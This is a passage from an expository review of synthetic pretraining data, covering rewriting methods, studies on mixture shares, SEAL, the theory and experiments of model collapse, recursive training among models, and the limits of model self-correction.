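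*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that training a model on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as giving it new text, and that after about 40 times, more repetition added very little.

Language models also have trouble learning facts that rarely appear in their training text. *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025) gives the example of which dataset a research paper used, a fact that may appear on only one page. Models also tend to learn a fact only in the direction the text states it, so a model that has read "A is B" may be unable to answer "What is B?" Stating the fact in several ways gives the model more chances to learn it.

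### Three ways to write training text

Suppose a collection contains two short documents. One says that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium in 1898 and named it after Poland. The other says that Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary ruled Poland in 1898. Three common methods might produce the following:

| Method | What the writer model receives | Example of its output | Where the facts come from |
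|---|---|---|---|
| New textbook material | The topic "radioactivity" | "Half of a polonium-210 sample decays in 138 days. How much remains after 276 days? A quarter." | The writer model |
| Rewriting | The first document | "Which element did the Curies name after Poland? Polonium, in 1898." | The human document |
| Connecting statements | Both documents | "When the Curies named polonium after Poland, there was no independent Polish state." | Both documents, and the writer's inference |

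Microsoft's phi models made textbook material well known from 2023 on. Synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining data for phi-4 (2024), according to *WRAP++* (2026). The phi-4 team argued that synthetic text particularly helps reasoning in large training runs, where more web text brings diminishing returns, but acknowledged that it provides little factual grounding and can lead models to invent facts. A model that is given only a topic to write about has to supply the facts from memory, so a model trained on its text can learn little that the first model has not already learned.

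When a language model rewrites an existing document, it has to phrase a good question or a clear summary, but the facts come from the document. A 2024 method called WRAP popularised this approach, and most large synthetic datasets now use some form of it.

EntiGraph, the best-known way of generating connected statements, is designed for small collections of documents. It lists the people, places and concepts in them, then has a language model write about how they relate to one another. Ten such items form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the amount of text can grow much faster than the collection, and each fact appears in many contexts. But the connections need some basis. *WRAP++* uses links between web pages to find related documents. When its developers paired documents at random, the language model made up connections, and the results were hardly better than with rewrites of single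 documents.

### How much of the text should be synthetic

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens each. They mixed web text with rewritten pages or with new textbook chapters, then measured how well the models predicted human-written text.

Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text alone. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text needed a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same prediction error as models trained on web text alone. Textbook chapters alone did much worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds did not.

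For pages rewritten in clear prose, the best share was about 30%. This figure is approximate because the finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which ordinary filtering could also do.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, started from pages that a filter had already rated educational. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the best collection of human text gave a score of 13.8. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems with solutions raised this to 15.3, and rewriting them as tables with a question raised it to 14.8. Rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia lowered it to 13.1, so changing the wording alone did not help.

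Every mixture with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat the human text alone, and those with 60% to 80% did best, scoring about 16.8. Those shares are at least twice what Kang and colleagues recommend. The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. A model needs training on human text to predict it well, whereas many benchmarks consist of short questions, which the rewritten pages resemble. Models trained on the table format scored 18.7 points higher on one reading test than those trained on the best human text, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations (7.7 against 9.3).

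The best share also depends on how scarce human text is. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, with repetition allowed. They added 32 rewrites of each document by Llama 3.1 8B, a much more capable model. The smaller model then did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. The rewrites, about 3.7 billion tokens in total, therefore helped as much as roughly 96 million new tokens of human text would have.

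Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the factor to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. In these experiments the best share of synthetic text was between 75% and 90%.

### What developers disclose

The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text and 800 billion of code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up about 40%, the same share as in phi-4. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection includes about 2 trillion synthetic tokens.

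Synthetic text can also add to the training data in particular languages. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English web pages into twelve languages of India. The Super model was trained on a further 100 billion tokens, of which 10% were synthetic and natural text in these languages. In tests on the Lightning model, higher shares helped more, but each increase brought a smaller gain. The translated pages still cover the topics that English-speaking authors chose.

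### Does a stronger writer help?

A model that rewrites training text needs some minimum ability, but more ability beyond that adds little. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than from a 3-billion-parameter one. But a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion one at writing questions and answers, and it was worse at rewriting prose.

Niklaus and colleagues found the threshold at about 1 billion parameters:

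| Writer model's parameters | Score of a 1.2-billion-parameter student | Score of a 6.2-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 27 billion | 14.8 | 16.7 |

Repeated runs differed by up to about half a point, so most of the differences below the second row could be noise. A more complicated prompt, which asked the writer to plan before rewriting, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter model. None of these comparisons covers textbook material, where a stronger writer should matter more because it supplies the facts.

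The variety of the writing model's output mattered more than the model's size. Training on text from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, gave an average score of 16.6, compared with 14.5 for text from a Qwen3 model of the same size. When both models rewrote pages as mathematics problems, all the Qwen3 texts in a sample contained a problem and a solution, but only 68% of the SmolLM2 texts had a complete solution. However, in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen3 texts opened with "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse, and suggest that a model trained on such uniform text soon has nothing more to learn from it. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which may explain part of its lead.

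### Distillation and self-improvement

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It can make the student much better, but the gains soon level off near the teacher's performance, according to research that Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite. Under the definition in the survey by Yang and colleagues, a loop can count as self-improvement even if all its gains come from such a teacher.

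Distillation can occur even when the model that writes the text has fewer parameters than the student trained on it. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the writers were finished models trained on far more than the 21 billion tokens the students saw, so they could pass on knowledge that the students lacked.

Kotha and colleagues removed this difference by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite human-written documents and then training the same model on the results, so the facts came from people but no stronger model was involved. On questions about a set of long articles and stories, training on the originals raised accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while training on the same number of rewritten tokens raised it by 16.6 points. The model was still improving after hundreds of rewrites of each document.

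The method helped much less with general questions about anatomy. Training on rewrites of an anatomy textbook added at most 3.0 points, whereas letting the model look up passages from the book added 12.6. Kotha and colleagues suggest that the method worked better for the articles and stories because those questions tested exactly what the documents contained, while the anatomy questions probably came from elsewhere.

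They also tested whether this kind of improvement could compound. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the training text with a 70-billion-parameter one added only 1.2 points, and training the writing model on the documents first made no clear difference. If a better model does not write better training text, a second round of the loop gains little from the first.

Kim and colleagues used a stronger model to write their synthetic text but argue that distillation does not explain all of their gains. Synthetic text helped the student more when they made it five times larger, and so closer in ability to the model that wrote the text. They also tried text written without source documents by a model trained on the same 200 million tokens as the student. This helped a single student, but the advantage disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many models. Rewrites still helped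 after averaging.

### Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues went further and trained the writer from scratch on the same collection as the student. Their method has three steps:

1. A search finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. A model that has already trained on the collection learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
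3. This model writes new documents based on ones from the collection, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated. To write a companion to a document, a model has to infer what the two have in common, and a student model can then learn that relation from the new text. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the relations were already in the collection and ordinary training had failed to extract them.

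The researchers compared three ways of training a model with 3 billion parameters: repeating a limited collection 20 times, adding synthetic text to it, and using much more real text. The accuracies are averages over six sets of questions:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Different real tokens available | 10 billion | 50 billion |
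| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion (37.5%) | 125 billion (12.5%) |
| Accuracy with repetition only | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

Synthetic text produced 42% of the gain that more real text produced in the smaller run, and 48% in the larger one. The second figure is less certain because the gains were small and synthetic text did better than real text on two of the six sets. The comparison matched the number of training tokens, so it does not count the computing power used to train the model that generated the text or to run it. The method also used one small outside model to measure the similarity of documents, but that model wrote none of the text.

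Automated fact-checking found errors in 15.1% of the writer's documents in the smaller run and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one example, a forum post about coffee in San Diego recommends Caffe Calabria and complains about average baristas at Café Lestat, but a synthetic version names Café Lestat as the best and calls its baristas amazing. The student still improved overall, but rewrites that had to keep to the facts would be better for teaching it details like these.

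### SEAL: a model that learns to write its own notes

In all these methods, people decide how the writer should present the material. Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), in which a model learns this from the effect its text has on training. It has two nested loops:

- **The inner loop** tests one set of notes. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications. A copy of the model trains on the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
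- **The outer loop** improves the note-taking. The model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the program keeps the set that led to the best answers for each passage. The model then trains to write notes like those.

A set of notes counts as good if the updated copy scores well, regardless of how the notes read. The passages, questions and correct answers all come from people.

After two rounds of the outer loop, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more useful notes than GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The table shows its accuracy on questions about new passages, when it trained on one passage at a time and on 200 together:

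| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A better prompt could have achieved as much. Before any outer-loop training, asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4% with one passage, and asking for a long list of implications gave 49.3%. SEAL apparently learned, in part, to write more. But outer-loop training also improved the results from these better prompts, reaching 55.6% with the rewriting prompt. Two rounds of training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points across the five prompts.

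In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for example whether to add rotated copies of the examples. SEAL raised the share of choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. This is weaker evidence, because there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that a human-designed training set-up could solve.

SEAL needs a lot of computation because every reward requires a training run. One round took 750 runs, three for each set of notes, and lasted about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Comparing an answer with a key, as in R1-Zero's training, takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

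As the model learned eight passages one after another, it also gradually forgot the earlier ones, though its accuracy on them did not collapse. The outer loop rewarded notes only for helping the model learn the current passage, so nothing discouraged updates that damaged older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing such damage.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle change itself with any program it can write. SEAL and this follow-up let the model choose only training data and settings, because a wider range of changes would be hard to generate and test.

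### Contaminated tests and lost variety

Rewriting can carry test questions into the training data in new words. Niklaus and colleagues searched for word sequences that also occur in their benchmarks and found them in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original web text. They take this as evidence that leaked questions do not explain the gains. But this search, like DeepSeek's, misses paraphrases, so the count may be lower partly because the rewriting model reworded some questions.

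Practising a test's format can also raise a model's score. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia generated questions modelled on the training portions of many public datasets, leaving out the test portions. In an experiment with 100 billion tokens, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6, and average mathematics scores barely changed. The uneven gains suggest that the model may have learned more about answering certain kinds of question than about science.

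Human text supplies variety that the writer models leave out. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower range of words in synthetic text than in web text. Niklaus and colleagues found that student models trained only on pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text was original. Most of the difference came from tests of everyday language and common sense. Both teams studied a single generation of students, with human text readily available. If each new model trains mainly on the previous model's text, the losses can build up.

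## Model collapse: repeated training on model output with no outside correction

When each new model learns only from the previous model's output, the losses build up into model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which the rare parts of the original data disappear, from late collapse, in which the outputs lose most of their variety and hardly resemble the original data.

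### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them by computing their average and variance (the average squared distance from the average). She then throws the measurements away, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

The fitted variance comes out slightly too small each time. Let σ² be the variance of the current curve. The average of N draws misses the centre of the curve by chance, with an expected squared error of σ²/N. The draws lie closer to their own average than to the true centre, by exactly this amount:

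expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/N = (1 − 1/N)σ².

With N = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With N = 10,000, halving takes about 6,900 generations.

In a typical run, the variance falls to about a quarter of its original value after 69 generations. The average variance over many runs is twice as high because chance widens the curve in a few of them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, since a developer trains a large model only once.

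Statisticians often divide by N − 1 instead of N when they estimate a variance, which removes the shrinkage on average. The curve still collapses, because the random changes in variance multiply from one round to the next. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves the variance at 99% of its starting value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with this corrected estimate and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The centre of the curve also moves at random, so the final height, which every draw then repeats, depends on chance.

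Language is closer to a list of separate items than to a curve, but rare items disappear in a similar way. An item with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If the next model learns only from that sample and copies its frequencies exactly, a missing item can never come back.

Complete collapse, in which only one item remains, takes much longer than the loss of rare items. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on model collapse, calculates that the expected number of generations until complete collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. For a model that trains on billions of examples, that would be far more generations than anyone will train, so the loss of rare items is the more practical concern.

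### Three sources of error

In the bell-curve example, all the damage comes from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues name two further sources of error:

- **Limited models.** A single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers will predict many people of in-between heights, however many measurements it uses. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next curve can copy the first exactly.
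- **Imperfect training.** The learning procedure may favour some solutions over others, so it can miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

These errors can reinforce one another. A flexible model may counteract the noise in its sample, or it may learn the noise and pass it on to the next model.

### A language model trained on its own Wikipedia

To test the effect on language, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

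Training on real Wikipedia articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later generations trained without any of the original text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, but they still predicted Wikipedia far better than the model had before training on the articles.

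When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

Later generations produced a larger share of sequences that were very probable under the first model, but also a larger share that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the results worse, roughly doubling the perplexity.

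The models generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline. Beam search follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so it discards unusual wording even when the model has learned it. Later experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) also showed a faster decline when models favoured probable words more strongly.

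### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues object mainly that developers do not normally throw away their old data. Meta, for example, trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. The researchers therefore compared two methods, replacing the data in every round and adding the new text to everything collected so far.

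In one experiment, researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote as much text as the original collection contained, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch. When the new text replaced the earlier data, models of every size got worse at predicting the original kind of text. When it was added to the earlier data, predictions stayed as good as before or improved.

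The larger amount of data does not explain this result, because models trained on a purely synthetic collection that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the experiment's original stories.

The mathematics is easiest to follow with a single number, such as an average height. Let mᵢ be the estimate after round i, and let eᵢ be the random error in the average of that round's new batch. If each batch replaces the last, then

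mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ.

If each error has variance v, the expected squared error after n rounds is nv, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the i − 1 old batches have an average of mᵢ₋₁ and the new one has an average of mᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ. The new batch makes up 1/i of the data, so

mᵢ = [(i − 1)mᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ] / i = mᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ/i.

Squaring the errors gives a total of

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

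which never exceeds vπ²/6, or about 1.64v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for a linear model that predicts a number from d inputs. There v = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data and T is the number of examples per round.

A purely synthetic collection that grows every round falls between the two cases. Its errors add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no limit:

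| Expected squared error, as a multiple of v | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data replace old | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Growing collection, all from the latest model | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| New data join old | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

After 100 rounds of accumulation, only 1% of the data are real. *Collapse or Thrive* likewise reports that models stay stable under accumulation even as the real share approaches zero, in fitting bell curves and in further training of language models.

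The protection was weaker for images. In a model that generates faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a different image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

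### When more data stop helping

Synthetic data may not be useful even if the error stays below a limit. In the linear model, 100 rounds of accumulation produce a hundred times as much data and an error of 1.63v. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about 0.01v.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make this comparison their definition of collapse. They ask whether a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the mixture grows. For a linear model with d inputs and many more examples n than inputs, the test error is about

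σ²d/n + p²c²,

where p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how far the synthetic answers differ from the real ones. The first term shrinks as data are added, but the second does not. A model fitted to the mixture ends up a fraction p of the way from the real pattern to the synthetic one, so its squared error is p²c² however large the mixture becomes.

They conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop progress, but a share that small does so only once the dataset is very large. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 10% synthetic share leaves a permanent error of 0.01, which equals the ordinary error with 100 examples per input. A 1% share leaves a permanent error of 0.0001, and the ordinary error does not fall that low until there are 10,000 examples per input. Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces the harm, but with enough data the best weight is close to zero.

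The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and define collapse differently:

| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as collapse | Error grows without limit over the rounds | More data no longer reduce the error |
| Synthetic share | Rises every round, with all old data kept | Stays fixed as the data grow |
| Errors in synthetic data | New random errors each round, which partly cancel | One consistent difference from the real data |

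Assuming a consistent difference is pessimistic if better models produce better data, and c² is zero if the synthetic answers follow the same pattern as the real ones. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) extends the theory and finds that synthetic data can also help by reducing a model's systematic error.

Experiments with language models give clearer evidence that improvement slows than that it stops. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Even a moderate share of imitations slowed improvement. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but their runs were too short to show this. The "real" stories had also been written by a language model, as in the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

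Kang and colleagues tested the idea at a larger scale, though for only one generation. They found no sign of collapse with rewritten web pages, but mixtures with textbook chapters followed the pattern the theory predicts. This fits the role of c², since a rewritten page stays closer to human text than a chapter written from a topic does.

Larger models may be more vulnerable to model collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues predict that poor synthetic data harms them more once the training examples outnumber the parameters. In their experiment with purely synthetic stories, larger models did better below 10 billion tokens and worse above 30 billion. Kang and colleagues found a slight effect in the same direction. With larger models, a mixture with one third rewritten text did marginally better than one with two thirds, but with more data the two-thirds mixture did better.

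### How selection changes the result

All these calculations assume that each model trains on the previous model's unfiltered output. Selecting which outputs to train on can make collapse slower or much faster, depending on where the selection standard comes from.

Suppose that each generation in the bell-curve example keeps only the half of its draws closest to the centre, which are the most probable under the current curve. The variance then falls to about 14% of its previous value in one generation, compared with 99% without this selection. Selecting outputs by the model's own confidence therefore speeds up the loss of variety. The sharpening that Huang and colleagues studied also relies on a model's own probabilities, but its goal is one good answer per question, so losing the alternatives matters less.

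An outside checker can reject errors to which the model assigns high probability, but the answers can become less varied even when every accepted answer is correct, as in the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues.

### Self-training with OLMo-2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested self-training on much larger language models than those in the earlier collapse experiments. They chose OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters because the original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. Each sample began with 0, 3 or 64 tokens of original text, and the model wrote the rest.

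The table shows the average score on six benchmarks, where higher is better, and the perplexity on the original training text, where lower is better:

| | 7B, tasks | 7B, perplexity | 13B, tasks | 13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| After 3 rounds, no original text | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| After 3 rounds, 3 tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
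| After 3 rounds, 64 tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

Perplexity and task scores were both slightly worse after three rounds in every setting. The only temporary improvement was in the 13B model's perplexity, which reached 9.32 in the first round without original text, but the model's task score fell in the same round.

The researchers also had the 7B model write three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under that model. None of these selections raised the average task score above its starting point of 59.9. Such a filter adds no information from outside the model, so it cannot separate confident mistakes from correct statements.

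To check that the training settings had not caused the harm, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens of the text that OLMo-2's developers had used for the next stage of pretraining. This raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 but left the 13B model's unchanged at 65.3. For the 13B model, the comparison therefore shows that self-generated text did harm, but not that other text would have improved its scores on these tasks.

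The cause of the decline is less clear. A measure of variety in the generated text had no consistent relation to the task scores. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the original text to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. Nakamura and colleagues therefore consider falling quality a major factor. They attribute successful self-improvement elsewhere to outside knowledge that people build into the process. Kotha and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since their model improved by rewriting complete human documents.

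### A recommender system with a fidelity filter

A recommender system predicts which item a user will choose next. Most users have bought or reviewed only a few of the available items, so the system has little data to learn from. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had such systems generate additional user histories and train on them together with the real ones.

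Suppose a customer bought running shoes, socks, a water bottle and a headlamp, in that order. The system starts with the shoes and socks and adds an item of its own, perhaps a cap. If the bottle or the headlamp still ranks high among its predictions for this customer, it keeps the cap and continues. Otherwise it stops extending that history, because the invented purchases no longer match what the customer wanted.

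The table shows how often the right item was among the system's top ten predictions in a test on sports products from Amazon:

| Round | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 4.74% | 4.74% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 4.72% |
| 2 | 5.17% | 3.84% |
| 3 | 5.28% | 2.10% |

The filter compares every synthetic step with the customer's real purchases, so the real data serve as both training examples and a check on the synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as needing no external data.

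The version without the filter collapsed even though the original data stayed in the training set, so accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumes random errors that partly cancel, but a recommender's invented histories may all err in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to such amplified biases.

Even with the filter, the gains eventually stopped. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the filter always lets some bad histories through. As the system improves, it gains less from the good ones, but the bad ones continue to do harm.

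### Models that train on each other's output

Text on the web comes from many models, so a new model may train on the output of competing models as well as its predecessors. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) simulated this with pairs of small language models. One model in each pair had private training data on science questions, the other had private data on school mathematics, and both trained on the same books. In each generation, the models wrote new text for a shared pool that both trained on.

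The table shows the results for two Llama models with a billion parameters each after 15 generations. Lower prediction error is better:

| | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

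When half the training data was synthetic, each model improved considerably on the other's subject and lost almost nothing on its own. Each model's text gave the other outside information, because it contained information from private data the other had never seen. When all the training data was synthetic, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics.

The models' answers also became more alike. When half the training data was synthetic, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical in meaning. Once each model has learned from the others' output, that output contains less information that is new to it. The experiment may understate the risk of purely synthetic training, because the prompts for new text always came from the real private data.

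In a larger network of models, the source of the synthetic data matters more than how much of the training data is synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to an unstable model, meaning one that receives no information from any stable source. A model that trains entirely on synthetic text from a stable model does not collapse.

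### If outside data disappear

Xie and Hu (2026) state in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. The proofs support this for simple models when each generation trains only on a fixed-size sample of the previous generation's output. But these proofs describe what happens after unlimited generations, and a few generations may do little damage if the samples are large.

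These proofs apply only if the real data disappear completely. When data accumulate, the real share may approach zero, but the original examples remain in the collection and continue to limit the error. A checker can also supply the outside information, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

### AI text on the web

Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. This is an upper figure for particular sites, not the whole web, and it does not measure how much of that text ends up in training data. The collapse experiments use synthetic text generated under controlled conditions, so they do not measure how the AI text already online has affected any commercial model.

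Data on the web accumulates more than it is replaced, since older human text remains available and people continue to write. Vu and colleagues found that the developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models reused old data and added new material, at least while they still published such details. People also choose and correct some of the AI text they publish, which could add outside information. But automated sites can publish thousands of pages without anyone reading them first.

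Shumailov and colleagues expect developers who collected text early, before language models were widely used, to have an advantage. They also warn that it is unclear how to track the origin of web text on a large scale. Developers can try to remove AI text with detectors or watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's output.

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) examine the limits of such filtering in an idealised game. An opponent secretly chooses a language and shows a generator valid sentences from it, mixed with the generator's own earlier sentences, some of which are wrong. The generator must eventually produce only new, valid sentences.

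If a fixed number of examples would be enough for every possible language, the repeated sentences do no lasting harm, because the generator can restrict its output at first and later ignore anything it has already produced. If the number of examples needed depends on the language, the repeated sentences can make that standard of success impossible to meet for some sets of languages. A valid sentence may appear in the examples after the generator has already produced it, and the generator cannot distinguish new evidence about the language from its own repeated output. A filter that removes all its past output therefore also removes some genuine examples.

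## Language models that write their own problems and grade their own answers

The OLMo-2 models in the previous section got slightly worse when they trained on their own text, even when a filter based on their own probabilities selected it. A model can also grade its answers, compare them with one another, or write new problems to practise on. These methods don't need an answer key, so they could extend self-improvement to tasks that lack one. They work only if the model's judgement of an answer contains information that the answer did not.

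### Revising an answer without outside help

The simplest method involves no training. A model answers a question, looks for mistakes in its answer, and answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on school word problems and on CommonsenseQA, the set of everyday questions with five choices each:

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revision with an answer key |
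|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

In the last column, self-correction stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. Earlier studies that reported large gains from self-correction had used a key in this way. On five-choice questions, the key alone could account for most of the gain. Once a model knows its first choice was wrong, four options remain, and two different random guesses will include the right one half the time. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

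When an accurate model revises its answers without an answer key, it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4 initially got 95.5% of the word problems right, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so revision would have helped only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not assess whether their reasoning was correct.

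Two other apparent successes had simpler explanations. In one, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem before answering. Debate scored 83.0% on the word problems using nine answers in total, but choosing the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In the other, a model revised text that had to include certain concepts. When the researchers put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

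Over longer chains of revision, a model's drafts tend to change less and less without getting better. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, had three small commercial models revise their answers ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Without outside help, the share of the text that changed from one draft to the next fell by 55% between the first two rounds and rounds 6 and 7. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the changes were not shrinking simply because the models had found the right answers.

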